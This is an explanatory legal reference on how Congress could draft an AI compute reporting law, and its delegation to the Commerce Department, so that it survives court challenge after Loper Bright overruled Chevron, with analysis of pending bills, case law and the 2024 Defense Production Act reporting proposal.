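# Drafting a compute reporting law that survives judicial review after Loper Bright

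## Compute reporting rules and how courts review them

A compute reporting law requires companies to tell the government how much computing power, or "compute", they use to build artificial intelligence (AI) models. Compute for a training run, which sets or adjusts a model's internal numbers, is measured as the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The United States has no such law as of December 2026. If Congress passes one, it will probably set the outline in a reporting statute and leave an agency, most likely inside the Department of Commerce, to settle the details in a regulation, the reporting rule. Companies that object to the rule can ask a federal court to cancel it. In June 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to the agency's reading, so a rule's chances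 in court now depend more heavily on the words Congress wrote.

### What a compute report contains

The core of a compute report is the number of operations used to train a particular model. A government could also require data center owners to disclose where each large cluster of chips is and how fast it can run, and require developers to give notice of planned training runs. The Commerce Department proposed a quarterly reporting rule along these lines in September 2024 but never completed it.

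American proposals usually set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used that figure. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, would also use it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip of the early 2020s, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run gets perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations take one chip about 7,900 years, or 32,000 chips about three months. Engineers can estimate the count for a standard network in advance by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by about six. A model with one trillion parameters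 and 17 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold.

Officials want these figures partly because compute is one of the few things anyone can know about a model before it exists. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, and runs of this size need buildings, electricity and tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Officials can also check reports against one another. Suppose a data-center operator reports a cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40 percent of peak, that cluster could finish a 10²⁶-operation run in about a month, so an official who has heard of no such run can ask how the chips are being used. But compute is a crude measure, because better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a finished model can do better on a hard question if it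 computes for longer. A compute report therefore helps an official decide where to look, but it is poor evidence that a given model is dangerous.

### From statute to judgment

Suppose Congress directs the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on "large training runs" and issue rules for them. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), passed in 1946, sets the default rules for making federal regulations and challenging them in court. Under its notice-and-comment process, the department publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment. Developers might object to the cost, and cloud companies might write that they cannot see what their customers compute. The department must consider the comments and answer the significant ones when it publishes the final rule, which ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days later. The evidence, the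 comments and the department's explanations make up the record, and a court will judge the rule on that record, not on reasons government lawyers offer later.

Congress can write the rulemaking procedure into the statute. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to use notice and comment for every regulation, and to issue several of the most important ones within 180 days of enactment. That is a short time to draft a technical rule, read the comments and answer them.

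Once the rule is final, a company or trade association that it burdens can sue the agency. The case usually starts in a federal district court unless the statute names another court. The judge usually decides without a trial, based on briefs from both sides about the statute and the record. The losing side can appeal and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. If the challenger wins, the judge may order vacatur, which cancels the rule, or may send the rule back to the agency to fix and leave it in force in the meantime. Vacatur leaves the statute in place, but if Congress left the threshold, the form and the deadlines to the agency, companies have nothing definite to comply with until the agency writes a new rule, which can take years.

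### The grounds of attack

Section 706 of the APA lists the grounds on which a court may set a rule aside. A challenger to a reporting rule would look first at statutory authority. If Congress told the department to collect reports from developers, and the rule also covers companies that only rent out chips, those companies will argue that the department exceeded its authority.

A court can still strike down a rule within the agency's authority if the rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge asks whether the agency reasoned properly from its evidence, not whether she would have made the same choice. The department might have the authority to set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and still lose because it gave no reason for the number or ignored a serious comment about how many universities the lower figure would cover.

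Opponents can also challenge how the agency made the rule. If the proposed rule covered only training runs but the final rule also requires the address of every large cluster, data-center owners can argue that they had no chance to comment on that requirement. Finally, a rule can violate the Constitution even if Congress clearly authorized it and the agency followed every required step. For example, a developer might argue that a compulsory report infringes its freedom of speech.

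Challengers usually plead several of these claims together, since one is enough to win. *Loper Bright* mainly affects the claim about authority, because courts tend to decide that claim by interpreting the statute.

### Chevron and Loper Bright

For forty years, an agency facing such a claim had a strong defense under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) describes the decision's two-step test. The court first asked whether Congress had addressed the precise question at issue and, if it had, applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept the agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The doctrine was based on the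 assumption that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it means the agency to resolve the ambiguity. Its defenders added that agencies know more than judges about the programs they run, and that they answer to the public through elected officials.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model using a count of operations that includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones, and the definition does not mention the operations used for that. Under *Chevron*, an agency that counted those operations would have had a fair chance of winning in court, since it needed only an ambiguity in the text and a reasonable interpretation. After *Loper Bright*, it would have to persuade the judge that counting them is the best reading of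 the text.

*Loper Bright* concerned a fisheries agency's rule that made the owners of herring boats pay for observers on board. Federal law let the agency require fishing boats to carry observers, but Congress had not directly addressed whether it could make these owners pay for them. Lower courts relied on *Chevron* to uphold the rule. On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and sent the dispute back to those courts. It based its reasoning on a sentence in section 706 that directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The majority read that sentence as confirming what judges already did in 1946, when they used their own judgment on legal questions and treated the executive branch's view as something that could persuade but not bind them.

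According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court in the 1940s deferred to a labor board's decision that newsboys were "employees" and to another agency's decision on whether a railroad was a coal "producer". The *Loper Bright* majority reasoned that those agencies had been applying a statutory term to particular facts, a task Congress had given them, rather than settling pure questions of law. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the dissent, had raised a more practical objection at oral argument, using a future AI statute as her example. She suggested that Congress knows it cannot foresee every question such a law will raise and would rather have experts than judges fill the gaps.

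Under Loper Bright, Congress can still give an agency discretion over a matter, but courts may no longer infer that discretion from unclear wording. When a court finds that Congress granted discretion, it checks that the agency stayed within the grant and reasoned properly. Courts may also give an agency's interpretation "respect", which the majority thought especially fitting when the interpretation dates from about the time Congress passed the law. That could help the first reporting rule under a new statute, but only slightly, because the judge still decides what the statute means.

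It is uncertain how much agencies will lose from the change. The Congressional Research Service expects most of the effect in the lower courts, which applied *Chevron* until it was overruled, whereas the Supreme Court had not deferred under it since 2016. It also notes that judges may compensate by giving more weight to agency views or by finding grants of discretion more readily. *Loper Bright* interprets the APA and does not resolve the constitutional arguments against *Chevron*. Congress can therefore respond by ordinary legislation, either by writing more specific statutes or by expressly delegating questions to the agency.

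### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Congress is considering three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, but none is law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

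The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) records that Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Trahan and others on July 23 as H.R. 9925, and that it went to two House committees. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revision changed at least one major term, the July version's ban on states imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk. The July version also contains the most detailed list of reports, and it sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a very large one, those figures rise to $5 billion and $10 billion.

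| Report in the July version | Whose duty | Timing | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Frontier developers | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model | Intended uses, restrictions, results of risk assessments |
| Incident report | Frontier developers | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Date, reason it qualifies, any link to internal use |
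| Risk summary | Large developers | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models |
| Registration | Large developers | Yearly | Names, offices, major owners, contacts |
| Compliance audit | Large developers, through an outside auditor | Yearly | Whether the company followed its own safety framework |
| Independent assessment | Very large developers, through a licensed verifier | At least every six months | Adequacy of safeguards, failures, recommended fixes |

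None of these is a report of training compute. A developer would need to know its operation count to tell whether the Act applied, but it would not have to report that number. The Under Secretary might try to require it by rule. The bill allows regulations that require "additional information" in incident reports, but those reports cover only models that have already had an incident. The registration statement must be in the "form and manner" the Under Secretary prescribes, but a developer would have a good argument that those words cover the form's layout, not new subjects. Under *Chevron*, the agency would have had some chance of winning on that point.

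Sen. Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organizations for testing, so the main reports under both schemes are model evaluations. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to report training compute in either, but their summary is short and could easily have left one out.

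The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, whose text Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released on December 2. Its evaluators would be government staff working inside the companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement of its outline from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, and again does not mention compute. The draft comes closer where it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to state and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, and the center could hardly enforce a limit on it without figures. But a company that received a demand for quarterly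 compute reports from every data center could argue that a power to set limits is not a general power to collect information, and a judge would have to decide.

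## What an agency may still decide after Loper Bright

*Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but agencies may still make binding decisions where Congress gives them the power to do so. Lawyers call that grant of power a delegation, and courts review a rule made under one more leniently than an agency's opinion of what a statute means. A company that sues over a compute reporting rule will usually challenge one particular choice, such as how to count operations. The rule's chances of surviving depend heavily on whether Congress delegated that choice to the Secretary of Commerce.

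### Three kinds of delegation

In two paragraphs of the Loper Bright majority opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the best reading of a statute may be that the agency has discretion, and he described three ways Congress grants it. Congress can give an agency "the authority to give meaning to a particular statutory term" or have it "fill up the details" of a program. It can also let the agency regulate under a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", which sets a limit but leaves room for judgment. *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, by the law professors Hickman and Wildermuth, treats these two paragraphs as the key to how courts should now review rules.

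The Court cited two statutes as examples of Congress giving an agency the power to define a term. One directs the Secretary of Labor to define an exemption from wage law for people who provide companionship to the elderly or infirm. The other requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when something "contains a defect which could create a substantial safety hazard", and requires the commission to define that phrase. Congress created the duty to report and left the agency to decide what triggers it, and a compute reporting statute could do the same.

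The Court cited two pollution laws as examples of looser wording. The Clean Water Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set extra discharge limits for a stretch of water that the national limits don't keep clean enough. A provision of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to study the health hazards of power-plant emissions and then regulate the plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA lost a Supreme Court case under that provision in 2015 because it had refused to consider cost when it decided that regulation was appropriate. Flexible wording gives an agency discretion, but a judge can still find that the agency failed to consider something the wording requires.

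A compute statute could use all three methods. Congress might let the Secretary define "cluster", prescribe the contents of a report, and require updates at "reasonable" intervals. Each grant would cover only its own subject, so the power to define "cluster" would not let the Secretary decide who counts as a developer.

### How a judge reviews a delegated decision

A judge first decides for herself whether the statute delegates a decision to the agency, because that is a question of law. If it does, and the Constitution allows the delegation, she determines its limits, again without deferring to the agency. She then reviews the agency's choice deferentially, asking whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision. The Congressional Research Service points out that courts reviewed delegated policy choices this way before *Loper Bright* and will continue to do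 so.

Suppose a statute requires developers to report "any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations". A developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text. It then uses 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards good results. Each stage is below the threshold, but together they total 1.1 × 10²⁶. The Commerce Department's rule counts both stages as one training run, and the developer sues.

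If the statute leaves "training run" undefined, the judge must find the best meaning of those words. She may look at dictionaries, how engineers used the term and the rest of the statute. The department's view can persuade her, but if she thinks the developer's reading is better, the rule fails even if it is sensible. Her answer may also be hard to change, because the *Loper Bright* majority held that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it. The department could not adopt a different meaning later just because training methods had changed.

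Suppose Congress had instead written "any training run, as defined by the Secretary by regulation, that uses more than 10²⁶ operations". The judge would then ask whether the department's definition falls within its power to define "training run" and whether the department gave good reasons for it, instead of choosing between the two readings herself. The department could justify counting both stages together by explaining that they adjust the same internal numbers, and that separate counting would let a developer avoid reporting by splitting its work. The judge could uphold the rule even if she would have preferred separate counting. The department could also revise the definition later, through a new rulemaking with new reasons.

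The added words delegate only limited authority. If the department defined "training run" to include customers' ordinary use of a finished model, the developer could argue that such use is not training in any sense because it does not change the model's internal numbers. A judge could well agree that the definition falls outside the delegation. The department could also lose with a definition that the statute permits if it had ignored a serious comment about how to count stages performed by different companies.

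Under *Chevron*, a court concentrated on the unclear term, and it was enough that Congress had given the agency rulemaking power somewhere in the statute. Now the court must examine the words that confer the power. Hickman and Wildermuth conclude that *Loper Bright* has in practice abolished delegations implied from silence or ambiguity. They disagree with scholars who think the new approach is *Chevron* under another name. They cite Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, who argues that courts could relabel many or even all of the old deference cases as delegation cases.

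Lower courts have not all gone that far. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) describes a December 2024 case in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court held that the Federal Communications Commission could revoke a Chinese telecommunications company's authorization to operate, although the statute mentioned only granting one. The judges inferred the power to revoke from the power to grant. Another court might not, so a drafter should add the few words needed to authorize revocation expressly.

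### What courts have done with new rules

Craig, a law professor at the University of Kansas, studied decisions that cited *Loper Bright* in the six months after the ruling, from June 28 to December 27, 2024. She included all of those from state courts (28), the Supreme Court (10) and the federal courts of appeals (111). From the federal district courts, she included the 121 decisions that the legal database Westlaw classed as examining, discussing or declining to extend the case, but not the roughly 150 that only mentioned it.

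Agencies usually lost when someone directly challenged a new rule. Of 37 lower federal court decisions, only six fully upheld the rule. The other 31 (83.8 percent) suspended it, cancelled it or sent it back to the agency. Agencies did much better with orders, which are decisions in individual cases, such as granting a permit or imposing a penalty. Courts upheld 54 orders (71 percent) and wholly or partly rejected 22.

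The 83.8 percent figure is a poor estimate of the odds that a future compute rule would lose in court. Sixteen of the 31 losses were temporary orders that blocked a rule while the case continued, and a court can grant one without finally deciding whether the rule is lawful. Several courts also reviewed the same rules, and at least six of the temporary orders concerned gender identity. In another loss, an appeals court sent a rule on pension investments back to the trial judge who had upheld it, so that he could reconsider it without *Chevron*. Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway, and she does not compare her figures with an earlier period.

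Craig's data are more useful for showing what the parties disputed. Leaving aside cases about the major questions doctrine, which demands clear authorization for agency powers of vast importance, courts treated the validity of a new rule as depending on the agency's authority eighteen times, but did so for orders only five times. Craig suggests that orders mostly reflect a program's daily operation, while rules are more likely to take a statute in a new direction. The first compute reporting rule would be new, so its defenders should expect a challenge to the department's authority even if the department's evidence is good.

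Two of the decisions in her count concern the same delegation but reached different results. Federal law exempts executive, administrative and professional employees from overtime pay and gives the Secretary of Labor the power to define and delimit those terms. The statute does not mention salary, but the Labor Department has long included a minimum salary in its test. In September 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld a 2019 rule that set such a minimum, reasoning that the power to define the terms covered a salary test. Two months later, a district judge in Texas cancelled a 2024 rule that raised the minimum sharply, because he found that salary had displaced the job duties the exemption describes.

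The same thing could happen to a compute threshold. If Congress let the Secretary define "developer of advanced AI", an operation count would probably be a permissible part of the definition, even if the statute never mentioned operations. A count so low that it covered every university laboratory with rented chips would be harder to defend, because a developer's lawyers would argue that the number had replaced the word "advanced".

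Now that *Chevron* is gone, an agency can also win without any delegation, but only if the judge agrees with its reading of the statute. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided in March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treated some kits of gun parts as firearms under a 1968 law. The justices read the statutory definition themselves and found that at least some kits met it. That was enough to uphold the rule because the challengers had attacked all of it before the agency applied it to anyone. In December 2025, the full bench of the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Loper Bright* and upheld a rule on overtime for federal employees, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Recasting Regulations* (2026).

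### How far a general clause reaches

Most regulatory statutes include a clause that lets the agency issue whatever rules it needs to carry out the act. Under *Chevron*, an agency with this general rulemaking power could usually claim deference on any ambiguous term. What the clause gives an agency after *Loper Bright* is much less certain.

Hickman and Wildermuth sort delegations by how closely Congress tied them to a subject. A specific delegation names the topic of the rules, even if it uses broad words. A New York State Bar Association committee counted 550 of these in the federal tax code. A general or "housekeeping" clause names no topic and usually appears among a statute's administrative provisions. The tax code also has a general clause, which lets the Treasury issue "all needful rules and regulations" for enforcing the code. A hybrid, their term for the kind in between, uses the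 broad language of a general clause but appears in a section about a particular subject. For example, a Clean Air Act section on nonroad engines lets the EPA issue regulations necessary to enforce the standards under that section.

If a rule falls within the boundary of a specific or hybrid delegation, they would have courts review only whether the agency's reasoning was sound. For rules that rest on a general clause, they think judges should decide for themselves what the statute means, while giving the agency's view some respect. They point out that none of the Court's examples in *Loper Bright* was a general clause, and that such a clause is limited only by the statute as a whole. They add that lawyers originally took general clauses to support only nonbinding statements of an agency's views.

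This is a proposal, and Hickman and Wildermuth acknowledge that the Court did not recognize general clauses as a category or hint at how to treat them. They also accept that Congress may have written some statutes in the *Chevron* years on the assumption that a general clause was enough. A judge may still uphold a rule under such a clause by finding that the agency's reading is the best one, and Hickman and Wildermuth think these rules may survive as often as the others.

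Court rulings on a general rulemaking clause can be hard to predict. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission banned most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival. It relied on a sentence in its 1914 statute that lets it make rules to carry out the act. In July, a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to block the ban, finding that the commission probably had the authority to issue it. In August, a federal judge in Texas set the ban aside, holding that the sentence did not authorize binding rules of that kind. Courts could disagree in the same way about a compute rule that rests only on a general clause.

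#### The herring-boat rule, again

The fullest argument about a general clause concerns the rule that the Supreme Court sent back in *Loper Bright*. The fisheries agency aims to have someone watch the catch on half of all herring trips. When it has too little money for its own observers, some boats must take a monitor and pay that person's wages and travel, which the agency estimated at $710 a day. A second group of boat owners challenged the rule in Rhode Island, in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*. Judge William Smith upheld it under *Chevron* in 2021 and again without *Chevron* in July 2025.

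Smith started with a provision that lets fishery plans require boats to carry observers. He reasoned that Congress did not need to say that boat owners would pay for them, because regulated businesses normally pay their own compliance costs. He also relied on a catch-all that permits other measures "necessary and appropriate for the conservation and management of the fishery". In his view, that wording gave the agency a large degree of discretion within limits set by ten national standards elsewhere in the statute, and earlier rulings had already found the rule within those limits. Finally, he pointed to a section that penalizes boat owners who fail to make "any payment required for observer services". He thought Congress was unlikely to have written that if it expected the government always to pay.

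The owners appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that argues for limited government, filed a brief supporting them. It argues that to "carry" a monitor means to transport one, and that paying the monitor's wages is a different obligation, which can take up to 20 percent of a boat's returns. Congress required such payments for other fisheries elsewhere in the same statute, so it knew how to impose them. On the statute's catch-all provision, the foundation relies on *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court read a catch-all in bankruptcy law in light of the specific powers listed before it. The foundation says that making boats pay for the government's monitoring is unlike any of the powers listed in the fishing law, which include quotas, permits and gear limits.

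On this clause, the foundation and Hickman and Wildermuth disagree, though less than it first appears. The catch-all is in a list of what a fishery plan may contain, so under Hickman and Wildermuth's test it looks like a hybrid, and the agency would deserve deference for choices within its boundary. But the test does not determine where that boundary lies, so a judge could accept that the clause grants real discretion over how to conserve fish and still hold that the discretion does not extend to who pays. Smith checked the rule against the national standards but said little about what sort of measure "other measures" covers. The penalty for unpaid observer bills better supports his result, because it is direct evidence that Congress expected some owners to pay.

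The foundation's brief is one of seven from outside groups that attack Smith's reasoning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, filed another, and its page *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2026) reports that the *Loper Bright* case itself was on hold in January 2026, so the outcome matters beyond these boats.

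A compute statute could easily face the same dispute. Suppose it required developers to report the operations, dates and chips used in each training run, together with "such other information as the Secretary considers appropriate". The Secretary could probably ask which data center the developer used, since that is the same kind of fact. If she demanded the results of safety tests, developers would argue that the catch-all covers only information like the items listed before it. They could well win, even though *Loper Bright* gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency flexibility.

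Broad authority over a subject may not be enough either. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Supreme Court told the federal appeals court in Washington to reconsider its approval of efficiency standards for gas furnaces and water heaters. The appeals court had upheld them by two votes to one, reasoning that Congress gave the Department of Energy broad regulatory authority. The American Gas Association said that the majority had wrongly deferred to the department's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court's order does not decide who is right, and the appeals court could approve the standards again. But even a well-drafted delegation cannot make a later administration defend a rule, and in this case the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, had backed the gas industry against standards that the previous administration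 set.

### Conflicting advice for drafters

Advisers to Congress on drafting after *Loper Bright* largely agree about the effect of statutory wording, but they want to use it for opposite purposes. A working group of twenty Republican senators, led by Eric Schmitt of Missouri, published a 150-page report in June 2025. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Legislative Drafter's Guide to Deference, Delegation, and Discretion after Loper Bright* (2025) summarizes the report's advice. Drafters should define every key term narrowly, imagine how a creative administrator might stretch each one, and avoid "reasonable", "appropriate", "necessary" and "as defined by the secretary". The aim is to leave agencies only "ministerial duties", meaning tasks that require no judgment.

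Applied to compute, that advice would produce a statute that sets the threshold, the counting formula and every item companies must report. The Secretary would only collect the forms and check that they were complete. Challengers would have little basis for disputing the agency's power, but the law would be hard to keep current. If developers adopted a training method that Congress had not anticipated, a judge would have to decide whether the formula covered it, and only Congress could change a formula that no longer fit. The report's warning about creative administrators is still useful to someone who wants to delegate, because a company's lawyers will read the statute just as creatively to narrow the agency's power.

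The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026) recommends that Congress delegate openly, using standard wording. Under its template, the Secretary "shall issue regulations" on a named subject, covering at least the items listed. The agency has 18 months to issue final rules, and its authority ends after ten years unless Congress renews it. Committees would also publish an inventory of the rules they understand each bill to authorize. According to the foundation, no chamber, committee or drafting office of Congress had changed its practice in the two years after *Loper Bright*.

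The foundation takes its models from places that already do something similar. Montana requires each grant of rulemaking power to include guidelines on what the rules may and may not contain. Maine requires its legislature to label each grant as either technical or important enough for lawmakers to review the resulting rule before it takes effect. In the European Union, a law that delegates this kind of power must define the delegation's objectives, content, scope and duration, and legislators work from agreed standard clauses.

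The template would suit a compute statute well, with some changes. A list of what rules must contain "at a minimum" sets no upper limit, so it invites the same argument as a catch-all once the Secretary goes beyond the list. Montana's requirement to say what rules may not contain would help set that limit. The ten-year limit would make Congress revisit a law about fast-changing technology, but if Congress missed the date, the government would lose its power to update the reports. The inventory would be more useful in Congress than in court. Smith gave no weight to legislative history in the herring case, quoting the Supreme Court's remark that it "is not the law", and other judges would probably treat a list in a committee report the same way, so Congress should put the list in the statute if it wants judges to honor it.

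Even some opponents of broad agency power accept express delegation. Ryan Mulvey, the lawyer who wrote the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's brief in the herring case, writes in the foundation's *Loper Bright's Penalty-Default Rule* (2026) that Congress need not regulate technical minutiae and can instead be clearer about the discretion it delegates. He also cites a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, in which several of the agency drafters interviewed thought it increasingly important to find a specific delegation for each rule and avoid relying on a general grant. The people who write the compute rule are therefore likely to look for a specific delegation in the statute, as its challengers will.

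In a compute reporting law, Congress would do better to delegate a short list of technical decisions, such as counting methods and report forms, and settle the rest in the statute. Those methods and forms will need revision as training changes, and courts have no special skill in either. Congress can decide for itself who must report and for what purpose.

### A model grant of authority

The clause below names each decision the Secretary may make and sets its outer limits. Subsection (c) states the delegation expressly, so a judge need not infer it. It avoids saying that Congress "commits" these matters to the Secretary's discretion, because the APA bars review of action "committed to agency discretion by law", and the phrase would start a separate dispute over whether anyone could sue. It also does not tell courts to defer to the Secretary on every question about the act, which would raise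 different problems. The general clause comes last, inside the section on reports, which ties it to a subject and keeps it from enlarging the duty to report. Other sections of the statute would define "developer" and "operator" and set the thresholds for a "covered" training run or cluster.

> **Model clause written for this reference: grant of authority**
>
> (a) REPORTS.—The Secretary shall issue regulations that require developers to report covered training runs and operators to report covered clusters.
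>
> (b) MATTERS FOR THE SECRETARY.—In regulations under subsection (a), the Secretary shall—
>
> (1) define "training run" and "cluster";
>
> (2) prescribe how a developer counts the operations in a training run, including when separate stages of training form one training run; and
>
> (3) prescribe the contents, form and timing of reports, which may cover only the amount, location, ownership and use of computing power.
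>
> (c) EXPRESS DELEGATION.—Congress delegates to the Secretary the discretion to decide the matters listed in subsection (b), within the limits of this section.
>
> (d) LIMITS.—This section does not authorize the Secretary to—
>
> (1) require approval for a training run;
>
> (2) limit the computing power that any person may use; or
>
> (3) require a report from a person who only uses a finished model.
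>
> (e) ADMINISTRATION.—The Secretary may issue other regulations necessary to administer the reports that subsection (a) requires. Those regulations may not expand who must report or what reports may cover.

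## Why authority borrowed from older laws is weak

Congress has never passed a statute delegating power over compute reports, but the executive branch has tried once to collect them. President Biden's administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry supplying the military during the Korean War. The attempt ended before any court ruled on it, but it still illustrates the trouble an agency faces when it bases a new reporting program on an old law.

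### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. In section 4.2, he told the Secretary of Commerce to require two kinds of report. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, would describe their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster would disclose its location and total computing power.

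The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, started with a mandatory survey of such companies in January 2024. In September, it proposed making the reporting permanent. The proposed rule, published in the *Federal Register* as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone else located in the country. They would have to report if they carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or if they acquired or built a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100 chips) and network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. They would also have to report if they planned to do either within six months.

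Notices would have been due every quarter. A company planning an August training run would have emailed the bureau by April 15, because that notice covered plans up to October 15. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover training activities and their security, who held the finished model's weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also had to cover "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks, and the bureau could add further topics. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row.

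The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It never issued a final rule. President Trump was able to end the program without a vote in Congress by revoking Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

The revocation removed Biden's instruction but left the underlying legal power in place. Congress gave that power to the President, and a separate 2012 order delegated it to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service still treated the 2012 order as current in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In principle, a Secretary of Commerce could propose the same rule again, and a later Secretary could drop it.

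The Defense Production Act also expires unless Congress renews it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950 but has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. The latest extension, in a stopgap spending law printed in the Congressional Record (2026), runs only until December 11, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few permanent provisions, but the information-gathering power in section 705 is not among them.

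A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and create a subcommittee to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defense. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill mentions no duty to report training runs.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person and "require such reports" as he considers "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the Act. Congress added that this power covers information for "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defense. The bureau regularly surveys industries for this purpose. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, it was preparing to ask about 500 manufacturers what was limiting 3D printing in defense production.

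These words delegate real authority to the President. They mention reports, make them compulsory and let the President judge what is needed. They also include "appropriate", which the *Loper Bright* majority gave as an example of a word that signals discretion. The best defense of the 2024 proposal is therefore that Congress granted a power to obtain information, the bureau proposed to obtain information, and requiring a report does not stop anyone from training a model.

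Critics argued that the power does not reach that far. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) objected in a comment that AI was not an emergency, that the reports would put trade secrets at risk and that the duty would continue indefinitely. The first objection is weak, since section 705 does not require an emergency and the Act also covers peacetime preparation. The Act partly addresses the second, since it forbids officials to disclose the information unless the President finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. The third is stronger because Congress wrote of "studies", and a study normally ends, whereas the bureau wanted reports every quarter for as long as a company stayed above a threshold.

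Mehra (2025) makes a more serious objection in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. She accepts that Biden had a plausible basis for requiring disclosure, but points out that the reports must help to carry out the Act. The Act is meant to secure supplies for the "national defense", which Congress defined to include military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have mostly used it to get more of something scarce, such as vaccines or rare minerals. AI is not scarce, and Mehra thinks the reports were really meant to inform future regulation. She would require a clear connection, or "nexus", between each demand and a concrete defense need.

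Her evidence about Biden's purposes is weaker than her reading of the statute. The passages she quotes about discrimination, displaced workers and the labeling of AI content come from the order's opening sections, not section 4.2. The bureau gave a defense reason for each item in its proposal. For example, it said it needed to know how many companies could build these models in case the government had to stimulate production, and how secure the models were before the military's suppliers relied on them.

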